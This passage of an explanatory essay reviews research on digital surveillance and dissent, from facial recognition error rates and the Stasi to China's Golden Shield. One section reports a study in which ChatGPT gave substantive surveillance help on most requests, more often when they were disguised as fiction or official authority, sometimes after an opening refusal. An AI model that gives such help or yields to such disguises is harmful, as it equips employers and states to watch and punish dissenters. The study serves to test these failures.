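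Faces are harder to identify in crowds. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published a test of the live facial recognition system used by London's Metropolitan Police. At the recommended setting, the system recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist as they walked past. With 10,000 faces on the list, it wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000. If 100,000 people walked past and five of them were on the list, police could expect four or five correct alerts and about 17 false ones. At looser settings, the system also wrongly matched Black people more often than others. Newer systems are probably better, but the test shows why a program that seems almost perfect in a laboratory can still produce mostly false alerts in the street.

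Phones reveal where people go, even without cameras. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. To name the person behind a record, an investigator must know from another source where that person was at those times. This is rarely difficult to find out about someone with a job, a home address and a bank card.

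Phone data can also show who is close to whom. In 2009 Nathan Eagle, Alex Pentland and David Lazer published a study of 94 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had carried specially programmed phones for nine months. Using only data on calls and physical proximity, they could infer 95% of the friendships that participants reported. Friends spent time near each other on Saturday nights, for instance, while colleagues who were not friends met during office hours. Workers who gathered in taverns could once keep similar information from their foreman. But the study was small, its participants all belonged to one university, and it inferred only friendships. There is little public evidence that software can reliably go further and identify, for example, the members of a strike committee.

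### Expertise on request

Designing a surveillance system takes technical knowledge, which used to be another obstacle for a small employer or a provincial police chief. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) tested how much of that knowledge a free chatbot would supply. Between March and May 2026, they sent the public version of ChatGPT 110 requests on subjects such as camera networks, profiling individuals and inferring private traits. Half were plain requests, and the rest used a disguise such as a fictional story or a claim of official authority.

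ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones, or 73 of 110 overall. It helped most often when a request combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12) and least often with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). Some answers opened with a refusal but then gave the help.

Hussain and Vincent chose the requests to explore the range of possible answers, so two-thirds is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. One person judged the answers, although two AI judges agreed with 85% to 95% of the judgements. The study covers a single product and did not compare its answers with web search results. Hussain and Vincent accept that much of the information is already available in scattered form, but argue that the chatbot helps by assembling it and adapting it to the user's situation. That help might matter a good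 deal to a factory owner, though it would matter little to a national security service with its own engineers.

Companies can block such users, as OpenAI has done with some accounts linked to China, but blocked users can run other models on their own computers. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. Refusals by commercial providers would therefore mainly delay a determined ruler.

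### What encryption protects and what it leaves open

End-to-end encryption undermines the main assumption behind the $70,000 figure, which is that the ruler can read the messages. The sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company that carries the message and anyone who taps the network get data they cannot read, however cheap their language model is.

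An encrypted message is still readable on the sender's and recipient's phones. Spyware can copy it there, police can seize an unlocked device, and an employer who owns the phone may have installed monitoring software on it. An AI assistant with permission to read the screen can also read the decrypted messages. But a ruler has to break into phones one at a time or in batches, whereas a single tap on an unencrypted network can yield millions of conversations. Encryption therefore restores some of the old limits on surveillance, because the ruler must choose whom to attack.

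It also leaves much of the contact pattern visible. A messaging company may know who wrote to whom and when, though some companies keep much less of this data than others, and the phone network can still roughly locate each device.

Encryption also cannot protect a group from its own members, since anyone in a chat can pass on what the others write. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that build a posting history over several months, earn people's trust and gain entry to the Signal and Telegram groups where protesters organise. The scenario is hypothetical, but he says the technology exists. The Stasi needed a person for each informer, so software that could do the job would remove another limit on staffing. Groups that admit only people a member has met in person would be harder to infiltrate this way.

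Encryption may be less secure than it looked a year ago. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. On December 5, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

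The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so it is unclear whether any messaging app is affected. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Old conversations are the more lasting worry for dissidents. A state that has recorded encrypted traffic for years could read it later if it found a way to break the encryption, and switching to a better method now would not protect messages it had already recorded.

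### The calibration dilemma

Even a ruler with access to everything has to decide whom to act against. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that this creates a "calibration dilemma". A program that looks for opponents gives each person a score, and somebody has to set the threshold above which a person counts as dangerous. Lowering the threshold means missing fewer real opponents (false negatives) but flagging more harmless people (false positives).

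The dilemma is severe because organisers are rare. Suppose there are 10,000 among 100 million people, and a program detects 99% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 9,900 organisers and about a million other people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred is an organiser. The NSA has attempted a search of this kind. According to Hussain and Vincent, its SKYNET programme analysed communication records from 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism.

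The ruler could raise the threshold until the program flags only 0.01% of innocent people, but the program would then miss more organisers. The middle row of the table shows this case, assuming the program still finds 60% of organisers. The last row shows a better program, which reaches the same 0.01% false-alarm rate without missing any more organisers.

| Program | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged | Organisers as a share of those flagged |
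|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 9,900 | 100 | 999,900 | 1% |
| Same program, higher threshold | 6,000 | 4,000 | 9,999 | 38% |
| Better program, 99% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 9,900 | 100 | 9,999 | 50% |

The better program flags 99% fewer innocent people. It still flags as many of them as organisers, but many governments would consider that precise enough. Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events" is therefore too strong.

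It is unclear whether anyone could build such a program, but error rates this low do exist for some tasks. When Desai and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon whether a person or an AI had written a text, it caught 97% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged one human writer in 9,687. But it also flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that a specialised detector had labelled human. That is about fifty times the earlier rate, though some of the flagged articles may really have been written by AI. In the example above, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would mean flagging 500,000 innocent people.

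This supports a better argument by Anastasopoulos and Lian, that people under surveillance keep changing their behaviour. Once they learn which words or routes attract attention, they avoid them, and the program's training goes out of date. The training data are also poor. Desai and colleagues knew which of their texts came from a machine, but the police have no complete list of secret organisers. They have a list of people they have arrested, and a program trained on that list will learn to find similar people. Local officials may distort the data further to please their superiors.

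### Second checks, indifference and known suspects

Further checks on the people the program flags would probably repeat some of its mistakes. An organiser's sister, a journalist who interviews organisers and a lawyer who defends them would look suspicious every time. If each check made its mistakes independently, a second check with the same error rates as the first would reduce the million innocent people flagged to about 10,000, and a third would leave about 100.

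Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human reviewers to become a bottleneck. Whether they do depends on how often the program flags people. At an hour per person, 500 officers could review a million flagged people in a year, far fewer than the 91,000 people the Stasi employed for a much smaller country. But if the program flagged a new million every day, it would need 125,000 officers. Automated checks would be quicker, and at the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, a million would cost at most $4 million. Human reviewers also don't necessarily review carefully. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six surveillance and policing systems in countries from the United States to China, and listed weak compliance by users among the features that left human oversight with no effect.

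Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that wrongly flagging innocent people builds up grievances and teaches citizens that obedience will not keep them safe. This is their reply to the objection that a ruler might not care about innocent people, and that a government could give a million people a warning or a travel ban, rather than prison, at little expense. They point to China's pandemic health codes, which could wrongly confine people with no clear explanation or workable appeal, and which officials in Henan reportedly turned red in 2022 to stop bank depositors from travelling to a protest. They count such grievances among the causes of the White Paper protests later that year. The Henan case was deliberate abuse, so it is weak evidence about calibration, but it does show how a system loses its claim to be neutral.

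Some false alarms might even help a ruler close offstage spaces, since people who have seen a harmless neighbour questioned may be more careful about what they say. But if the ruler punishes the silent almost as often as the outspoken, people have less reason to keep quiet, because silence no longer protects them. A ruler who wants to silence people therefore needs less accuracy than one who wants to find organisers, but still needs some.

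Starting from somebody the police already suspect weakens the dilemma most. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of a known person and much less reliable at picking unknown ones out of millions. But a known person has contacts, and organisers are far more common among them than in the general population. Suppose that one organiser has been in touch with 1,000 people, of whom 50 are also organisers. The program with 1% false alarms would flag about 50 organisers and 10 others, so five out of six flagged people would be organisers. The contact patterns that encryption leaves visible make this narrower search possible.

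Many workplaces are in the same position, even without tracing contacts. If 150 of a company's 500 employees complain about pay in messages the company can read, a program with these error rates would identify 148 or 149 of them and wrongly flag three or four others. The employer would have a nearly accurate list of discontented employees, almost a third of the staff, and would have to decide what to do about them.

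## Experiments on people who know they are watched

The 150 discontented employees in that example complained in messages that the company could read. If they had known this, some would probably have kept quiet, and the program would have found fewer of them. To measure this effect, researchers tell some people that they are being watched and others that they are not, then compare what each group says it would do.

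### Informers and servers at two universities

The most useful experiment of this kind for Scott's argument, in Xu Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, compared surveillance by machines with surveillance by informers. In-person surveillance depends on betrayal by neighbours or friends, who pass on what they hear, usually in return for something, and may lie to settle a private quarrel. Computers collect data without anybody entering a circle of friends, and without the sights and sounds that normally warn people of a listener. Xu therefore expected digital surveillance to damage trust less and cause less resentment, though he expected both methods to deter protest.

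In March 2019 Xu's team approached students in the dining halls and on the main roads of two universities in northern and western China. About half agreed to take part, and 539 filled in a paper questionnaire, for which they were paid five yuan (about 75 US cents). Xu used paper because students who had just read about online monitoring might have censored themselves in an online survey.

Every student read the same story, in which the university orders the residents of a new hall to move into one of its oldest and worst-maintained buildings without consulting anyone or reducing their rent. The residents consider complaining to the Ministry of Education through its online mailbox. They are more likely to succeed if more of them complain, but the university may interrogate anyone it identifies and put a demerit on their record.

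The story then had one of three endings:

- **No surveillance.** The mailbox accepts anonymous complaints, so the university does not know who takes part.
- **In-person surveillance.** The university has promised benefits to some students in the hall, who will secretly report anyone who complains or promotes the protest. The reader does not know who these students are.
- **Digital surveillance.** The university can identify the same people by monitoring students' online activity through its internet servers.

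Of the 539 students, 353 answered the main questions both before and after reading the ending, so Xu could measure how much each student's answers changed. The table compares these changes between students who read about surveillance and those who read that there was none. An asterisk marks a difference that chance would produce less than one time in 20, according to a test in which Xu reshuffled the students among the endings 1,000 times.

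| Question | Scale | Average | Effect of informers | Effect of digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can you trust the students in your hall? | 0 to 10 | 6.1 | −1.4* | −0.6* |
| Do you approve of the university's policies and actions? | 0 to 10 | 5.2 | −1.4* | −0.3 |
| What share of your hall will complain to the ministry? | 0% to 100% | 44% | −18 points* | −16 points* |
| Will you complain to the ministry? | 1 to 4 | 2.3 | −0.12 | −0.28* |
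| Will you express your discontent online? | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Will you express it in front of other students? | 1 to 4 | 3.2 | −0.18 | +0.04 |

Informers reduced trust more than twice as much as digital surveillance did. They also did far more harm to the university's standing, which supports Xu's suggestion that digital surveillance has spread so quickly partly because people resent it less.

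Xu concludes that both kinds of surveillance deter participation. The evidence is good for digital surveillance but mixed for informers. Informers greatly reduced how many others students expected to complain, but the fall in students' own willingness was small enough to be due to chance. A second statistical model did find a significant fall, but its margin of error is unreliable because it was calculated by treating each university as a single cluster, and there were only two. Xu's explanation is that the complaint was online, so students may have thought they could hide it from informers in their hall. A street protest might have given a different result.

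The fall in trust is partly built into the story, since students who read that some people in their hall are informers have a reason to trust the hall less. This makes the result unsurprising but not wrong, because real informers reduce trust for the same reason. It is more interesting that digital surveillance also reduced trust, since nobody in that version betrays anyone.

Answering the same questions twice may also have influenced the students. The other 186 students answered only once, after the ending, and their answers about trust differed systematically from those who had answered before. Xu thinks the repetition made people consider the question more carefully. Both surveillance groups in the table answered twice, so the repetition is more likely to distort the size of each group's fall than the difference between the two falls.

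### Trusting friends without expecting them to act

Scott thought people spoke most freely in a safe setting and in safe company. In Xu's experiment, students under digital surveillance still had most of that safe company. They trusted each other slightly less but were as willing as before to complain in front of other students. However, they expected far fewer people to join them. In a hall of 100 students, the average guess would fall from 44 complaints to about 28. A student who would complain only if at least 35 others did would then keep quiet, even if she was no more afraid for herself than before. She could still confide in other students, but she would have much less hope of acting with them.

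Xu estimated that the fall in willingness to complain came from students' beliefs about whether others would join, and that lower trust made almost no difference. This fits Kuran's theory well, but the evidence is weaker than for the effects in the table, because Xu could assign the endings at random but not students' beliefs about each other. A frightened student may both refuse to complain and assume that everyone else is frightened too, in which case the belief would not be the cause of the refusal. Xu adjusted for age, income, party membership, interest in politics and several other characteristics, but not for how much the story frightened each student.

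The students also had no chance to correct their guesses, because they answered alone and Xu's team kept friends who arrived together from talking. In a real hall they could ask each other, and some might discover that more people were willing than they had feared. The 16-point fall is therefore best understood as a change in what students expect before they discuss the matter. Informers make that discussion much riskier, because anyone a student asks could be one. If digital surveillance leaves people willing to talk face to face, they may be able to undo some of its effect on their expectations.

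Such talk can work in a hall of 100 people, but it takes much longer to reach a workforce of 10,000, and the obvious shortcut is to go online, where people are monitored. Xu's story also left the students somewhere safe to talk, since a university's internet servers cannot record a conversation on the stairs. He did not test what they would do if they thought their phones were picking up their conversations.

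### The Tianjin explosions

Xu looked for the same pattern outside universities. On August 12, 2015, explosions at a chemical warehouse in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people. Chinese censors deleted posts about the casualties, the warehouse owners' political connections and the government's response. Researchers in Hong Kong who tracked the microblogging service Weibo recorded a tenfold rise in censorship from earlier that month.

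The explosions happened to occur during interviews for the 2015 Chinese General Social Survey, which covered nearly 11,000 people across the country. Xu compared internet users interviewed in the two weeks before the explosions with those interviewed in the two weeks after. On a five-point scale, belief that the law really protected public criticism of the government fell by 0.72 points, and belief that petitions could go ahead without obstruction fell by 0.75. Trust in other people barely changed. In the experiment, too, people became more pessimistic about political action but not much more suspicious of each other.

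This comparison is much less reliable than the experiment. Only about 470 people in the two-week sample answered each political question. When Xu used one week on either side instead, confidence in free speech appeared to rise, although that could be due to chance. With three weeks, confidence fell by only 0.31 points, and trust rose slightly.

The effects of the disaster are also hard to separate from those of the censorship. Support for the government also fell, which Xu attributes to the explosions. People who blamed officials for the disaster might have lost faith in petitions even if nobody had deleted their posts. Xu replies that confidence in petitions fell further in provinces where more counties had taken part in a police camera programme. That reasonably supports his interpretation, but the same test for free speech gave a result that could be due to chance. The survey also did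 not compare the effects of censors and informers, and it measured what people thought they were allowed to say, not what they said.

### Learning what the system is for

The students in Xu's experiment learned about the monitoring from a questionnaire. Governments are rarely so open and usually present their systems as protection against crime or disease. Three other experiments in China tested what happens when people learn that the state also uses such systems for political control.

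*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 750 students at three universities. Social credit systems reward or punish people for how "trustworthy" they are, and a low rating can make it harder to get a loan or a train ticket. Some students read how a local system had punished a drunk driver, some read how one had punished a citizen for criticising the government, and some read about both. Average support was 7.5 out of 10, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Reading about the punished critic lowered support by 12%, but reading about the drunk driver did not raise it. Support fell more among students who relied only on state media, where criticism is rare. The researchers found only one sentence about possible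 political repression in 646 state media reports on social credit.

In a separate online survey of 2,028 people, 62% said they would see a friend with a low social credit score differently or hesitate to think well of them. At least ten local governments had rules for punishing petitioners or protesters through social credit systems. A published score could therefore cause dissenters to lose some of their friends, even without an informer. But the question was hypothetical, and people might be more forgiving if they knew that their friend had lost points for signing a petition.

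In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) asked about specific technologies. In March and April 2023 they ran the same online experiment on two samples, of 1,049 and 1,084 people, most of them under 40. Everyone read that digital surveillance helps catch criminals and control epidemics. Some also read that the state uses it to collect information on citizens' daily lives, to suppress dissent, or both. The passage on dissent gave real examples, including the use of health codes against bank depositors.

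Respondents rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). On average, cameras in public places scored about 3.35, cameras in residential areas about 3.30, tracking people's phones around 2.7, and analysing their phone activity, including conversations, 2.2. Reading about both political uses reduced support for the two kinds of camera by 4% and 5.4%, and for the two kinds of phone monitoring by 11.6% and 12.6%.

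Chen and Zhan also interviewed police officers in a southern Chinese city in 2022. The police could get location records with permission from city authorities, but needed provincial approval for data from the messaging service WeChat. They preferred location data because it was convenient and accurate. The police may therefore find it easier to learn that two people met than what they wrote to each other.

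Chen and Zhan call the point at which acceptance turns to opposition a "resistance threshold". But their respondents only ticked a box, and someone who opposes phone monitoring may still carry a phone and say nothing.

In *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2025), Guo and Kostka studied how it feels to know one is being watched. In June and July 2023 they showed each of 4,507 people one of nine stories about a character called Xiao Zhang. In some versions, Xiao Zhang discovers that the authorities are recording Xiao Zhang's own payments, journeys and chats. In others, a friend explains that cameras capture everyone who goes outside, or Xiao Zhang finds that posts have disappeared. One version mentions neither surveillance nor censorship.

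All eight stories about digital control reduced positive feelings such as happiness and security. Only three clearly increased negative feelings, and all three involved surveillance of Xiao Zhang personally. Helplessness, disgust and anger generally rose the most. Helplessness and anger may have opposite political effects, since helplessness tends to discourage people from protesting while anger can motivate them to protest.

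People also became much more critical when Guo and Kostka asked how they would feel about the controls in Xiao Zhang's position than when they asked about the government's real policies. Most effects on answers about the real policies were too small to distinguish from chance. Guo and Kostka suggest that respondents may have hidden their opinions of the real government, or may have found ways to justify policies they have to live with. Kuran would call hiding those opinions preference falsification, but justifying the policies would mean that people had partly accepted the surveillance.

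Guo and Kostka also held 50 interviews in ten Chinese cities. One person saw no difference between cameras and "other people on the street". Interviewees reacted far more strongly to the monitoring of private chats. One was disgusted that WeChat monitored private conversations, and another found it "really shocking" to learn that somebody had monitored a private group. Their reactions suggest that they had treated their chats as an offstage space.

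Rulers who are open about political monitoring may therefore lose some support, but the loss in these experiments was modest. A 12% fall from 7.5 leaves average support at about 6.6 out of 10. None of the three experiments measured whether people who learned about the monitoring then said less to their friends.

### Wikipedia after Snowden

Evidence from democracies comes closer to measuring behaviour. In June 2013 Snowden's leaks revealed PRISM, a US government programme for online surveillance. Penney (2016) studied whether the leaks changed what people read on the English Wikipedia, using 48 articles on subjects from a US government list of terrorism-related terms, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". These articles received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

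Penney fitted one trend line to the monthly views before the leaks and another to the views after them. The second line started about 30% below where the first ended. Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports in its summary *Chilling Effects* (2016) that the fall was larger for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive. Fear of attracting attention would produce this pattern.

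The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praises Penney's care but notes that he had data only for desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That gradual move would not normally cause a sudden drop in one month, and Penney ran the same analysis on Wikipedia as a whole to check for a general decline. But he had only 32 monthly totals, so a few unusual months could shift either trend line. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have increased interest in terrorism just before the leaks. An earlier MIT study, which Penney used as his model, found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by only 5%. The leaks probably discouraged some readers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

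Looking up dirty bombs was lawful, and the government had not threatened to punish anyone for it. It is not dissent, though, and most readers probably had no political purpose. If surveillance discourages reading, it can affect what people know before they talk to their friends.

### Curtains in a phone factory

All the experiments described so far added surveillance or told people about it. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) instead gave some workers more privacy. He studied a mobile phone factory with 14,000 employees in southern China. Managers could see right across the production floors, and the colour of a worker's hat showed their job and rank. Whiteboards and computer terminals displayed each line's output and quality.

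Bernstein first wanted to know what workers did when they thought no outsider was watching. Three students who had grown up partly in China took ordinary jobs on the assembly lines and lived in the factory dormitories. Only three managers knew who they were. During breaks, the students recorded what they had seen in an office on another floor. They gathered about 800 hours of observation in a month.

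They found that workers were hiding better ways of doing their jobs. Experienced operators taught newcomers tricks that made the work faster or easier, and told them to return to the official method when a manager came near. Explaining an unofficial method to a manager took time and could cause trouble, even if the method worked. The open floor was meant to let managers learn from the workers, but managers mostly saw workers performing for them. Bernstein calls this the transparency paradox.

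He then put curtains around a few randomly chosen assembly lines and compared them with similar lines over five months. The curtains hid the workers from managers and others on the floor, but not from each other, and the factory kept counting their output. Output on the curtained lines rose by about 10% to 15%. Behind the curtains, workers swapped tasks to relieve boredom and clear bottlenecks, tried out improvements, and spent less effort on appearing to work correctly. The gain lasted, so it is unlikely that the workers were just responding to the novelty of an experiment.

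The workers' secrets benefited their employer, whereas Scott's foot-draggers used unobserved time to do less. Bernstein mentions older factory studies that are closer to Scott's cases. Workers in those studies deliberately restricted their output, and did so even more when managers were in sight. In one study, managers with orders to make surprise inspections telephoned ahead to say when they would arrive and which route they would take. Close monitoring can therefore give an employer a less accurate picture of the work, especially when the people doing the monitoring would rather avoid trouble.

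The experiment provides less evidence about dissent. The students worked on the lines for only the first five weeks, and workers who were talking about a strike might not have told a newcomer. The curtains worked because managers had no other way to see how the work was done. A camera above each workstation, with software that recognised every movement, would have made them useless. Later ethnographies of monitored workers describe workplaces closer to this level of surveillance.

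### What a short experiment leaves out

Researchers cannot ethically expose anyone to real punishment for dissent. Xu chose a housing dispute and an online complaint partly to keep his students safe, and the worst threat in his story was an interrogation and a demerit. He argues that surveillance which deters such a mild protest should deter riskier ones more, and that the effect should be stronger on everyone else because students are the group most likely to protest. The second argument is doubtful because people who would never have protested have little willingness to lose, and a worker with unpaid wages may be harder to deter than a student complaining about a worse bedroom.

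The experiments were also short. Most of Xu's students finished in about five minutes, while people in a monitored society have years to learn what the authorities notice and what they ignore. In a second paper, *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (2025), Chen and Zhan argue that surveillance makes people more compliant in everyday matters, but less so as they get used to it and reassess the risks. Those people would be testing the limits, as Scott's tenants did. Long exposure could also keep people compliant, if frequent arrests kept them afraid or if they gradually lost their objections, as Kuran suggested.

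Finally, the people most afraid of surveillance have the most reason to avoid a survey about it or to give safe answers. Chen and Zhan tried to measure this by checking whether respondents skipped political questions more often than harmless ones, and their results held up when they allowed for it. But that method cannot detect someone who answers every question and lies. Bernstein's students heard what workers said among themselves, but only by concealing who they were, as an informer would. Statistics covering several years, such as those Xu analysed for Chinese counties that joined the Golden Shield police surveillance project, can capture lasting exposure to surveillance and real punishment. However, they contain even less of what people say to each other in private.

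## Statistical studies of surveillance and protest

Governments usually place more informers and cameras where they expect trouble, so a town with many informers may have many protests even if the informers prevent some. To measure the effect of surveillance, researchers therefore look for places that got more or less of it for reasons unrelated to how restless people were.

### Informers and trust in East Germany

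Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied how Stasi surveillance varied across East Germany. The country was highly centralised, and its districts had no power to make laws. But each of the Stasi's district offices decided how to watch its territory, and some recruited far more informers than others. In the 1980s, the share of people who spied for the Stasi ranged from 0.12% to 1.03% across counties, with an average of 0.38%.

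Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. To exclude factors specific to one county, they used only the differences in surveillance predicted by the number of informers in the rest of each district. They took their outcomes from a household survey that has followed East Germans since June 1990, and matched people to the county where they lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

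They report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread around their average. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of informers, or about 70 more in a county of 50,000 people, reduced trust in strangers by 0.098 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the ranking to about the 46th percentile. Political interest fell by 0.261 standard deviations, which would move the same person to about the 40th percentile. People were also 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote, and they earned about €84 less a month.

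The survey did not measure trust until 2003. Citizens had been able to read their Stasi files since 1992, so some may have lost trust when they learned who had informed on them rather than while they lived under surveillance. Lichter and colleagues reply that political interest just after reunification and turnout in the 1990 elections were already lower in heavily watched counties. This is good evidence of early political withdrawal, but it does not show when people stopped trusting each other.

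The main threat to the result is that something else may also have changed at the district borders. Neighbouring counties did not differ significantly in industry, religion or earlier voting, which makes this less likely. But the comparison included only 14 districts, so a few unusual ones could strongly affect the result. The result also depends heavily on the method. Across all counties, people in places with more informers trusted strangers slightly more, and the relationship became negative only when Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties.

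Trust in strangers is an imperfect measure of offstage spaces, because someone who distrusts strangers may still speak freely to a sister. The effects were smaller among people born after 1973, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime. The survey also did not directly measure protest, and East Germans protested in large numbers in 1989 despite the informers.

### Secret police and strikes in Poland

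A correction has weakened evidence from Poland that surveillance could provoke protest. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2021, corrected 2024), Hager and Krakowski counted the secret police officers in 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region in the south. Only 49 of these municipalities ever had an officer. Officers recruited and supervised informers, so their number is a rough measure of the whole network.

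Hager and Krakowski compared these numbers with 276 strikes by the Solidarity movement between 1980 and 1986. They also found a rare measure of everyday resistance in the unpaid "voluntary" work that the communist government expected people to do on Saturdays. Officials recorded the value of this work from 1975 to 1979. Because many people signed the attendance list and then did nothing, a low value per person suggests foot-dragging.

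One additional officer was associated with 0.16 standard deviations more strikes, after controlling for lasting differences between municipalities and for region-wide events. It was also associated with 0.07 standard deviations less foot-dragging. Scott's work suggests the opposite, that repression pushes people from open protest into quiet resistance.

But the police may have sent officers to towns that were already becoming restless. To account for this, Hager and Krakowski used the regime's campaign to turn Catholic priests into informers, which began in 1946. Priests who became informers helped the police recruit others, partly by passing on what they heard in confession. The Church decided where priests served, mostly to fill vacancies, so it was largely a matter of luck whether a town had a priest whom the police could pressure.

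In the original article, this method gave an estimated increase in strikes of 0.154 standard deviations per officer. Hager and Krakowski included control variables, such as local wealth and ethnic diversity, in only one of the calculation's two stages. With the controls in both, the estimate fell to 0.038, with a margin of error from about −0.06 to 0.14, so the true effect could be zero. The estimated reduction in foot-dragging grew from 0.128 to 0.171 and remained statistically significant.

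Hager and Krakowski point out that this analysis was only one of several and relied on a small number of municipalities. That is fair, but it was also their best answer to the objection that protest attracts police surveillance. Surveillance now seems a possible but unproven cause of strikes in Poland.

Their explanation is still worth considering. They interviewed 20 people and analysed the testimonies of 62 dissidents, in which anger was the emotion most closely linked to surveillance. They also argue that suspicion gave people a reason to defy the government openly. In 1977 Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice without knowing that it housed an opposition group. The members suspected him of being an agent, so he had to show that he was not an informer by taking part in a public hunger strike. He agreed, and the group let him in.

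These testimonies come from people who became dissidents. People who were frightened into silence had less to tell and were less likely to leave a record, although friends of one activist remembered that he stopped working for the union after his first encounters with the secret police.

Hager and Krakowski's explanation for the fall in foot-dragging is less convincing. They suggest that Solidarity's leaders kept members disciplined to give the government no excuse for violence. But Solidarity did not exist until 1980, and the figures for Saturday work end in 1979. Fear could explain the fall, although interviewees did not mention fear, and foot-dragging was also lower where officers had no orders to look for it. The result counts against the idea that everyday resistance survives when surveillance makes open protest too dangerous.

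### Xu's theory of the ill-informed ruler

Kuran's protesters did not know how many others shared their views. In Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), the ruler has a similar problem. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so the ruler cannot tell committed opponents, who might organise a protest, from discontented people who would only join one.

A ruler who cannot identify the organisers of a protest can try to keep their potential followers at home by providing things that benefit everyone, such as clinics, schools and pensions. Xu calls this nonexclusive co-optation. It will not win over the organisers, but they need followers. If the ruler can identify the organisers, arresting them is usually cheaper.

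Suppose a county has ten protest organisers and 1,000 potential followers. Building a clinic would cost 5 million yuan and keep most of the followers from protesting, while arresting an organiser would cost 50,000. If the police know who all ten organisers are, arresting them would cost 500,000 yuan and prevent the protest without the clinic. If the police know only two, the other eight can still organise, so the county has a reason to build the clinic.

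Xu's theory predicts that better surveillance will lead to more targeted repression and less general spending. Even people who never oppose the government would lose, because they had benefited from spending driven by its fear of opponents it could not find. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships without large incomes from natural resources, since a ruler with enough oil money might pay for both repression and general spending.

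### The Golden Shield

Xu tested the theory on about 3,000 Chinese counties and urban districts, using the gradual introduction of the Golden Shield. The first phase of this police project created population databases and internet monitoring tools, and put identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. An official in Sichuan told Xu that when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

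About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how much outcomes changed in the two groups. For example, if security spending rose 30% in counties with the system and 20% in the others, he would attribute the difference to the system. For the second phase, which added street cameras, he compared 660 pilot counties with the rest. The pilot counties' cameras began operating in 2008, 2010 or 2012.

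| Outcome | Phase | Difference in counties with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | Databases and tracking | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
| Welfare spending | Databases and tracking | 30.7 million yuan lower |
| Agricultural spending | Databases and tracking | 9.9 million yuan lower |
| Education spending | Databases and tracking | No clear difference |
| Political prisoners per year | Street cameras | 0.08 to 0.10 more, on an average of 0.13 |
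| Hospital beds | Street cameras | 2.4% fewer |
| Grain production | Street cameras | 4.7% lower |
| Welfare centres and school pupils | Street cameras | No clear difference |

The ranges come from two statistical methods, which Xu treats as giving a lower and an upper limit. Welfare spending still grew in counties with the system, but more slowly than in other counties.

The number of political prisoners nearly doubled relative to the average, but it was small to begin with. An extra 0.095 prisoners per county amounts to about 63 people a year across the 660 pilot counties. Xu took the figures from a US congressional commission's database, which contained 4,531 usable cases between 2006 and 2017. The database leaves out anyone whose detention never became known abroad. If the theory is right, a few arrests may still be enough, because the police are removing the people whom others would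 have followed.

The evidence that repression increased is stronger than the evidence that government generosity fell. Before the cameras arrived, prisoner numbers followed almost the same trend in the last group of pilot counties as in counties that never joined. The security figures are less certain because they include ordinary crime-fighting and cover only two years after the first phase ended. Prefectures that finished early may also have had more ambitious police chiefs. Grain production is a poor measure of government generosity because growing cities also lose farmland. Several of the more direct measures in the table barely changed.

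By 2017 pilot counties were arresting no more activists than other counties. Xu suggests that the police had already caught most dissidents or that people had learned to hide, but says he cannot tell which. The cameras may also have spread to other counties, since the pilots were meant as a demonstration for the rest of the country. Chen and Zhan found that compliance faded, which offers some support for the idea that people adapt. Their evidence comes from two other pilot projects that happened to coincide with national social surveys.

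### Facial recognition and unrest

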